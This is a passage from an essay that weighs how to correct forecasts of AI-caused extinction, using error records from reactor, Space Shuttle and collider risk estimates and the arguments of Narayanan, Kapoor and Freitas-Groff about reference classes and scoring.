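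Their participants did better than either shortcut, but still not well. If someone gave a country a 20% chance of going nuclear within 5 years, the formula implies 36% within 10 years and 67% within 25. Most people who started at 10% or more gave later figures lower than the formula implied, as if they had adjusted too little from their first answer. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may instead have expected the risk to change over time, but they don't think this explanation fits the period from 1997 to 2022.

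In 1997, specialists and generalists also estimated how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists' average was 5% for the next 10 years and 40% for the next 100, which matches a constant risk of 5% per decade. The generalists' averages were 13% and 42%, although a constant risk of 13% per decade compounds to 75% over 100 years. Part of that gap may come from averaging, because a few people with very high answers can raise the 10-year average a lot, but their 100-year answers cannot exceed 100%.

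For AI, the formula needs more care, because the forecasters expect the yearly risk to change. The AI experts' medians in the XPT imply an extinction risk of roughly 0.003% a year until 2030, 0.05% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.04% a year afterwards. Compounding the first figure to 2100 would give only about 0.2%, not the 3% they stated. Their forecasts can still be consistent, since they may think that dangerous systems will not exist before 2030. But anyone who starts from a short-run estimate and adjusts too little, as many of Tetlock's participants did, will get too low a figure for the century.

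### Events the study left out

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had small samples, crude measures of expertise, a poor probability scale and a schedule that left little time for thought. They also say that they asked easy questions in a placid period of history. The nuclear results depend on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because they appeared in both years' questions.

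For AI risk, the study's choice of questions matters most. To give forecasters a fair chance, the study included only subjects where between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. It left out events with rates near zero because anyone can score well on them by always answering no. Most estimates of AI catastrophe fall in the range the study excluded. In the XPT, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 5%, right at the study's lower limit. Both groups' median estimates for extinction were well below that limit, even by 2100.

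The probability scale, which went up in steps of 10 percentage points, was also too coarse to show the disagreement about AI. The organisers told participants to round any chance closer to zero than to 10% down to zero, so the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would both have been recorded as zero. The study therefore can't show whether people who say 3% are better calibrated than people who say 0.38%, and the authors recommend a finer scale for future work.

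The nuclear war question is the one exception to the 5% rule, and it shows why long-range forecasts of such events are so hard to score. No such war occurred in the 25 years after 1997, so the specialists, who had given it a lower chance, scored better than the generalists. If one had broken out before 2007, the generalists would have scored better. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been about a 28% chance of no war in those 25 years.

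## The case for past estimates of rare disasters

Tetlock and colleagues left out events with rates near zero, but engineers have been estimating the chances of such events for more than half a century. Before a new type of reactor or spacecraft runs, someone usually has to estimate how likely it is to fail disastrously, with few or no past failures to count. The case for using the errors in these estimates to correct AI forecasts is that AI forecasters, though they study a different technology, also have to imagine how a disaster could happen and judge how likely each route is.

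This way of working also gives a reason to expect estimates that are too low. An engineer's total is the sum of the causes on a list, so omitting a cause can only lower it, while other mistakes can raise or lower it.

The natural way to correct an estimated frequency is to multiply it. If past accidents happened four times as often as engineers predicted, an analyst using that record would multiply the new estimate by four.

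### Reactor core melts

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission at first relied on a poll of experts to estimate the chance of a reactor losing its coolant and both its emergency cooling and containment failing. The commission put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

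In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, used a more systematic method called *probabilistic risk assessment*. Analysts list the ways parts and safety systems can fail, estimate how often each failure happens, work out which combinations cause an accident, and add up the chances. The study estimated that a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, would happen once every 20,000 reactor-years. CCNR's *All About Meltdowns*, an anti-nuclear group's copy of the study's summary, mentions some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation without a melt. Even if a core melted once every 100 reactor-years on average, there would be a 13% chance of no melts in 200 reactor-years, so engineers could learn very little from experience alone.

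By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Three accidents had melted cores: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared this experience with the 1975 figure. The multiplier depends heavily on which accidents and years one counts:

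| What is counted | Frequency per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 figure |
|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Every melted reactor (three at Fukushima) | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 |
| The two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| The one accident in the next 11,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1.8 |
| Only the accident from a known risk | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

The last row counts only Fukushima, leaving out Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Benjamin and colleagues explain that Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the 1975 study had not considered. Chernobyl began with operators' mistakes of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. Both accidents belong in the count used to correct an AI estimate, because the correction should reflect how much such studies leave out. An engineer could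 reasonably exclude them when judging how well the study handled the causes it did list.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the study's figure. The 10 is probably too high, because it comes from a period that happened to contain two of the three accidents. Even the 4 is based on only three accidents. If the study had been exactly right, 15,000 reactor-years would have produced 0.75 accidents on average, with about a 4% chance of three or more. Allowing for chance, the count is compatible with any multiplier from about 0.8 to 12. The study also covered only American reactors, and only one of the accidents happened in the United States.

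The study's range was more accurate than its central figure. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the study put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 reactor-years. The actual frequency of core melts falls inside that range, although the range may refer to a slightly different kind of accident. The reactor record therefore supports raising an estimate, but gives little reason to widen a range that already spans a factor of 100.

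Later assessments included more causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reassessed five plants in its report NUREG-1150. It described failures that engineers had understood less well in 1975, such as leaking seals on coolant pumps, and new ways to stop an accident in progress. It also advised caution about any core damage figure below 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, because of the remaining uncertainties. In *Severe Core Damage Frequency and Insights from CANDU 6*, Santamaura, Nguyen and colleagues give a figure below that threshold for a Korean plant, 6.1 in a million per year, or about 1 in 164,000. Their figure covers only events that start inside the plant, which excludes a tsunami like the one that struck Fukushima, and nobody will be able to check it against experience for a very long time.

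### The Space Shuttle

Before NASA lost a Space Shuttle, estimates of the chance of losing one on a given flight differed by a factor of 1,000. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, says working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. In the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA director gives the agency's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues also list an analysis by Weatherwax that gave 1 in 35.

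The Shuttle flew 135 times. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia in 2003.

| What is counted | Frequency per flight | Multiple of the engineers' figure | Multiple of the managers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| One loss in the first 25 flights | 1 in 25 | 4 | 4,000 |
| One loss in the next 110 | 1 in 110 | 0.9 | 900 |
| NASA's later estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 | 8 | 8,000 |

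Two losses are enough to reject the managers' figure. If it had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' figure the chance is 39%, so the losses don't show that the engineers were wrong. From the same two accidents, an analyst could get a multiplier of 1.5 for the engineers' estimate or 1,500 for the managers'. Unlike the managers, the XPT's participants had no launch schedule to protect, so the engineers seem the better comparison.

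The 1 in 12 figure is a reconstruction from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at each stage. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that gives slightly different odds, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. NASA completed the first 24 flights safely. If those odds are right, it had only a 7% chance of doing so, so either NASA was lucky or the model overstates the early danger.

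The Shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time", according to a news report reposted on collectSPACE. But the engineers' and Weatherwax's estimates were much closer to it than the managers' were.

Benjamin and colleagues tried to isolate the risks that even careful analysts would have missed. To represent what analysts would have believed without the accidents, they took the reconstructed risks and lowered the chances of the two kinds of failure that the accidents had revealed. By this method, the real risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted.

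They made a related comparison for uncrewed rockets, where failures are plentiful. Worldwide, 390 of 4,378 launches failed between 1957 and 1999. Soviet engineers developed the Molniya and Soyuz rockets under extreme time pressure, and these rockets' early failure rate was about 10 times what known risks would explain. For the American Atlas, developed under less pressure, it was about 3 times. Delta, which used parts already improved on an earlier rocket, had hardly any excess failures.

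If AI resembles any of these rockets, it is probably not Delta, because companies are competing to develop new kinds of AI system. But nobody had stated the rockets' "known" risks in advance. Benjamin and colleagues inferred them from how failure rates later fell. The rocket multipliers therefore measure how much engineers learned from failures and are only indirect evidence about forecasting errors.

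### Warnings that proved false

A fair record of disaster estimates should also include warnings of disasters that never happened. If experts often warn about harmless things, an analyst who corrects every estimate upwards will make many of them less accurate.

In a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 health and environmental warnings that earlier writers had called false alarms. They counted a warning as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four warnings met both conditions: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize.

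Of the other 84 cases, they classified 28 as real risks and 32 as unsettled. In 11, no government had acted. The remaining 13 involved either a further danger that the critics had ignored or a trade-off between two risks.

Four out of 88 is under 5%, but that share is a poor measure of how often warnings are false. The four are 12.5% of the 32 cases in which Hansen and Tickner decided whether the original danger was real. If every unsettled case also turned out to be harmless, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. The rule about government action also excludes some warnings that were clearly wrong. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is not among the four, because governments kept recommending the vaccine. Excluding it makes sense in a study of overregulation, but a study of how often warnings are wrong should count it.

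Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that an earlier version of the review had accepted some highly uncertain risks as real without any demonstrated harm, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. With such criteria, he wrote, even a nonexistent risk could pass as real, which might explain why the review found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but they are confident that there are few genuine false alarms.

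Even if everyone agreed on the categories, the review would be hard to use as an error record because, like the reviews of old invention forecasts, it gives no probabilities to compare with the outcomes. For example, in 1976 a new flu strain infected 12 soldiers at an American army base and one died. The government planned to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. How wrong the officials were depends on how likely they had thought an epidemic was. Without such probabilities, the review gives no multiplier to compare with the ones from reactors and the Shuttle.

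### *Probing the Improbable*

Some risks have produced no accidents to count. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva began smashing particles together, critics worried that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had strong arguments that it would not. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, replied that such an argument gives the chance of disaster only if the argument itself is sound. They wrote the full chance as

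P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the disaster happens, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, which is the figure a safety report gives. P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument has a serious flaw.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the disaster happens is still about one in a billion, so the total risk is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

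The report's own figure has almost no effect on this result. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have not published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Correcting that figure with the same assumptions about flaws also gives one in a million.

Ord and colleagues estimated how often scientific arguments are flawed from the rate at which journals retract papers. A study of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, had found a raw rate of about 6 in 100,000. Using a statistical model, the study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treated the retraction rate as a lower bound, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

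They also broke the chance of a sound argument into three parts:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

T means that the underlying theory is adequate, M that the model built from it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. The physicist Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. A model failed in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test because the designers left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. For calculations, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. They thought one error per 1,000 simple calculations was a reasonable guess for risk analysts.

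One safety analysis of RHIC, an earlier collider in New York State, put the risk that the collider would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

Tegmark and Bostrom later found a flaw in the safety case, after RHIC had run for five years. Physicists had relied partly on the Earth's survival of natural collisions of the same kind. But people can only observe a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, an even smaller upper limit than the original one.

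Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster at the LHC would have to be for its risk to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a one in 10,000 chance of a flawed argument, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They could see no good reason to assume it was that low, and called for more analysis. They praised the latest safety study, though, for using several arguments in turn. The study argued that black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, which would make natural ones stop in dense matter. If that is wrong too, dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

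### Were retraction rates a suitable record?

The case for using retraction rates is that Ord and colleagues needed to know how often apparently sound scientific arguments fail, and retractions are a large public record of such failures. Their conclusion also doesn't require a very precise rate. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments were flawed, the second part of the sum would still be 100 times larger than a one in a billion risk.

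The record is a poor match in other ways. It comes from biomedical papers, and Ord and colleagues note that different sciences may have different error rates. About 38% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for misconduct, which Ord and colleagues had set aside. The adjusted rate is between 16 and 160 times the raw one, so it depends mostly on a statistical model. A collider safety report also gets more scrutiny than an ordinary paper, though the RHIC flaw lasted for years.

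A larger problem is that retractions give only P(not A), the chance that a safety argument is wrong. No record shows how often disaster follows when one is, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to use. They reply that almost any value would be higher than one in a billion, so allowing for flaws must raise an estimate that low. By the same reasoning, allowing for flaws would lower an estimate close to 100%.

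Using retraction rates to correct estimates of AI risk would change most of them very little. Suppose an argument about extinction risk has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 would rise from 0.38% to 0.48%, and the AI experts' from 3% to 3.07%. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 would rise about 1,000-fold, from 0.0001% to 0.1%. The correction matters most for tiny probabilities, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) remarks that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

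A 1% flaw rate is also surely too low for an informal forecast about 2100, which isn't derived from tested theory or submitted to a journal. With a flaw rate of 50%, the corrected estimate would be 5.2% for the superforecasters and 6.5% for the AI experts. The assumed 10% would contribute 5 percentage points of each, so the analyst would mostly be replacing the original forecast with a guess about the risk if that forecast is wrong.

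### Objections

Reactors and spacecraft have known parts, many of which engineers can test to failure. Nobody has comparable data on how an AI system might cause a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* calls this difference one of degree, since the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either. The serious failures of reactors and spacecraft came from interactions that tests of separate parts tend to miss, such as foam from the fuel tank hitting Columbia's wing. If analysts miss such causes in machines that engineers have designed and tested, they will probably miss more in AI.

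But this reply doesn't show that the multiplier applies to AI estimates. Engineers' totals are too low partly because their method adds up only the causes they have listed. A forecaster who judges the chance of an AI catastrophe as a whole may already allow for unlisted causes, perhaps too generously. An analyst should therefore apply the multiplier with more confidence to an estimate built from separate scenarios than to an overall judgement like the XPT medians. There is a separate dispute about whether extinction is too unlike any accident for the multiplier to apply to either kind of estimate.

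Another objection is that investigators look hardest at estimates that an accident has already discredited, much as people remember the sceptics who dismissed flight. This applies less to the 1975 study, which any history of the subject would include because it was the first full assessment of its kind. Still, a lack of accidents rarely shows that an estimate was too high. If the true risk were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, there would be a 47% chance of seeing no core melt in 15,000 reactor-years. Accidents eventually expose estimates that were too low, but those that were too high can go unnoticed for decades, so the known errors probably exaggerate how often engineers underestimate the risk.

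Defenders of risk assessment can also point out that estimates improve, though for the Shuttle the improvement came largely from the accidents. Just after the Challenger accident, a study for NASA put the risk at 1 in 78 per flight, close to the final 1 in 68. Hamlin found that the Shuttle became hardly any safer over its first 25 flights and that large reductions in risk came only after events such as the two losses. Some later changes made it more dangerous. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris struck the Shuttle and the risk rose by about 80%. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk before the 87th flight was still three times what a detailed assessment would have shown.

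Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, so the most relevant past estimates are the first ones, made before any accident. Smaller AI accidents could still help forecasters improve, provided they have the same causes as the worst ones.

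## The case that no past record fits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that any past record can make an estimate of extinction from AI reliable enough to act on. In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can try to justify an estimate to a sceptic in three ways: citing similar past cases, deriving the probability from a theory, or relying on personal judgement. They think all three fail for AI extinction, which would make any estimate of it a guess, even after an analyst corrects it with an error record from physics or geopolitics.

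They don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts, but they object to governments using them to restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of AI models that anyone can download. Even a 1% risk, multiplied by billions of lives, could seem to justify stopping AI development, so they want that estimate to have a basis the public can examine.

### Past cases, theories and track records

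An *inductive* estimate extends a pattern found in past cases. Its accuracy depends on how closely the process behind the new event resembles the one behind the old events. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% depending on which past data the insurer uses, which is good enough for insurance. Choosing past cases is harder in geopolitics, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hopeless for AI extinction. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it. But they concede that the difference from other subjects is "a matter of degree, not kind", because no event has one clearly correct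 set of past cases.

A *deductive* estimate comes from a theory of how the event happens. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the energy rises. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture. No similar theory exists for AI, because the risk depends on unknowns about technical progress and governance. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must do as many calculations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method much less reliable than asteroid physics, and the resulting estimate doesn't address loss of control.

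A reader commenting under the essay raises another problem, that the risk depends on what people do about it. For asteroids, an analyst can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to prevent one, then how much a defence would help. For climate change, the analyst can assume that nobody cuts emissions for the climate's sake. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product. A low estimate might therefore mean that the forecaster thinks AI is harmless, or that they expect a great deal of safety work, and these have very different implications for policy.

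That leaves *subjective* estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that XPT participants gave and found mostly speculation. For example, AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe people out by accident, or it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. They think a good record on other questions doesn't make up for the lack of a better explanation. If someone who is excellent at predicting elections announced, with no evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because skill at predicting elections is no sign of skill at predicting alien landings. They think the same goes for predicting human extinction from AI.

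They also doubt that reciprocal scoring, the XPT's method of rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, can replace a record of outcomes. The XPT's medians are now public, so participants in a future tournament could score well by staying close to them. Forecasts might then converge even if nobody had learned anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They find no useful reference class or precise model for AI risk, and add that the effects of policies are uncertain too, even in direction. They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave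 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because the 2% was a good estimate given the measurements available at the time, although astronomers had a theory of orbits to base it on and AI risk has no equivalent model.

They don't seem to have changed their minds in 2026. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their own writing, still lists the 2024 essay as one of its foundations. They also don't claim that the danger is imaginary. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan includes existential threats among "valid things to worry about", though he expects AI's effects to take decades.

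### Two forecasters with nearly the same score

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if skill at forecasting ordinary events carried over to extinction, scores could not be used to identify who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and both forecasters know all of them. F always reports the true probability, while G never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a true chance of one in a million. For F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

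The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The numbers are so large because F and G disagree on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. If ε is G's minimum of 0.01, F's average advantage per question works out as

logarithmic score: ε²/4 ≈ 0.000025

Brier score: ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

The advantage is smaller under the Brier score because that score squares the error. If an event cannot happen and G gives it a 1% probability, G loses 0.0001 under the Brier score but about 0.01 under the logarithmic score.

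Luck matters far more than this, since a single score typically varies by about 0.5 under the logarithmic rule and 0.2 under the Brier rule, depending on the question and the outcome. Averaging over N questions reduces the effect of luck only by the square root of N, so detecting an advantage one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many questions. The number of questions needed is therefore on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier rule. Narayanan and Kapoor left out the constants. Including them raises the numbers to about 2 billion and 2 trillion, which makes their case look even stronger.

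The result depends heavily on the setup, though. Forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, so F and G would share most of their luck. Asking mainly about unlikely events would also help.

| Questions | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, true chances from 0 to 100% | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same for both, true chances from 0 to 100% | 110,000 | 80,000 |
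| Same for both, true chances from 0 to 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

These are approximate figures, but they bring the task down from impossible to merely laborious.

The even spread of probabilities also makes G's fault look milder than the one that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. Among events with a true chance below 1%, the average chance in their example is 0.5%, so G typically overstates it only about twofold. Someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million is much easier to catch. If 1% were right, about three of the events would happen in 300 independent questions, and there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. By the same reasoning, it would take about 100 questions to catch someone who says 3% about things that practically never happen, and about 800 to catch someone who says 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling the overestimation of such risks "empirically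 undetectable". They are right about still smaller numbers, since checking estimates of 0.01% would take about 30,000 questions.

By contrast, assuming that both forecasters have perfect knowledge makes the comparison unrealistically easy. Under the Brier score, F would lose the whole advantage by misjudging every probability by 0.06 percentage points. Real forecasters make much larger errors, so a total score is nearly useless for judging how they handle small risks. An evaluator would have to collect their low probabilities and examine them separately.

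The logarithmic score penalizes underestimates severely, and the penalty is infinite for a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this encourages unsure forecasters to choose the high end of their range. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million will get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. But the average is also the right figure for calculating expected deaths, so the scoring is hardly distorting the estimate.

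### Every probability depends on a class

The logician John Venn observed in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any person or event belongs to many classes, and that an outcome may be more frequent in some than in others. An insurer would give a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons a different chance of reaching 80 depending on whether it classed her with smokers or with runners. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But an insurer may have good statistics on smokers and on runners, and none on smokers who run. The narrowest class for extinction caused by AI contains no past cases.

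The problem most obviously affects *frequentism*, the theory that defines a probability as how often something happens in a class. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects versions of the other main theories of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. Some versions escape it, but Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should use the resulting probabilities to make decisions.

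This supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A forecaster who calls 3% a personal judgement still has to explain which facts led to 3% rather than 0.03%. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling probabilities beliefs doesn't settle which objective considerations should constrain them.

But if every probability has this problem, it can't by itself be a reason to reject estimates of AI extinction. People sensibly use doctors' forecasts and insurers' prices even though no class is uniquely correct. Unlike the AI forecaster, though, an insurer has a large number of cases, and will find out from the claims if it has grouped drivers badly. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for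 any individual.

Precedents don't guarantee agreement either. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about existential risks. Two estimated the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure. Both kinds of accident have happened before, yet the estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues still think that researchers must quantify existential risks to set priorities, and they recommend wider use of structured methods for questioning experts.

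### Freitas-Groff's priors

In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff attempted what Narayanan and Kapoor would soon call impossible. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gathered event records that might bear on superhuman AI and used them to calculate *priors*, the probabilities from which a forecaster starts before considering more specific evidence. His priors for human extinction by 2070 ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the records. These are his figures for a 50-year period:

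| Past cases | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable one arose | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Harm from existing AI systems | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |

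The average for species is more than 1,000 times the average for known threats. Freitas-Groff gives reasons for and against each class. People who argue that AI could be dangerous often compare it to a more intelligent species, but biological extinctions may have different causes. Asteroids are a natural benchmark for things that could kill everyone, but they have no goals, and an AI system with goals might be more dangerous.

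Changing how one counts can matter as much as changing the class. No invention has caused human extinction, so the rates for inventions are above zero only because of Freitas-Groff's starting assumption, which gives a rate of 0.5/(n + 1) after n inventions with no extinctions. The lowest rate, 0.61%, comes from counting 81 separate inventions. The highest is about ten times as high and comes from counting about seven broad categories instead. For species, using a geometric average instead of the ordinary one lowers the figure from 6.7% to 0.5%.

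Critics call this sort of exercise "reference class tennis" because each side can keep proposing classes that suit it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He also calls his work rough and doesn't want anyone to treat the priors as final.

The spread mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The highest prior is about 1,700 times the lowest, while the two XPT medians an analyst might hope to choose between differ only by a factor of eight. Freitas-Groff has a case against more extreme claims, because most of his classes don't support a better-than-even chance of extinction, and someone who puts the risk at one in a billion should explain why nearly all of them are misleading. His case against very low estimates is less secure than it looks, because three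 of the five classes include a rate of zero and the final figure depends on his weights.

### Replies

Tetlock has argued that events can look unique without being so. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed likely to in 2015. But a forecaster could treat "Grexit" as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, all of which have happened many times. Narayanan and Kapoor quote this example and accept that this approach may work for geopolitics, but they answer that even Grexit was far less unusual than extinction from AI.

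The answer is hard to reconcile with their concession that similarity comes in degrees. On that view, a distant class should be weak evidence rather than none, and the natural response is to give the number little weight and use a very wide range. To reject the number altogether, they need a threshold below which evidence doesn't count. They take it from the principle in political philosophy that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle is defensible, but someone who isn't making laws, such as a charity deciding what to fund, has no particular reason to apply it.

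Their case against reference classes also applies mainly to event records. Using an error record requires only that people misjudge their own uncertainty in a similar way across subjects, not that electrons or energy prices resemble an AI catastrophe. The story about the aliens challenges this assumption too, since it casts doubt on whether performance on one subject carries over to another. But the story concerns a good record used to gain trust. A bad record may carry over more easily, because a forecaster who is overconfident about elections would surely not become more believable about aliens. So an error record might justify widening a range even if no record could justify trusting one. The objection that nothing fits still applies to how much to widen the range, which remains unclear.

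The sceptics themselves find it hard to avoid relying on records from other subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who gives the XPT some weight should prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. That research covered other subjects, and they apply it to AI extinction. The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a similar judgement in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She thinks predictions vary so much because "we are clueless", but that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

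Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that skill at predicting AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, is evidence of skill at predicting later ones, if the outcomes are clearly defined. So on their view, the objection applies fully only to the chance that a dangerous ability leads to extinction, not to the chance that AI gains that ability.

If estimates are unreliable, low ones are unreliable too. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that estimates should start from zero because the base rate of human extinction is zero. But survivors could never observe any other base rate. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers a different reference class, popular predictions that technology would destroy civilisation through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming. Civilisation has survived all four so far. But if each threat had carried a 10%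 risk, civilisation would still have had a 66% chance of surviving them all, so this history can't rule out a 10% risk from AI. The essay accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

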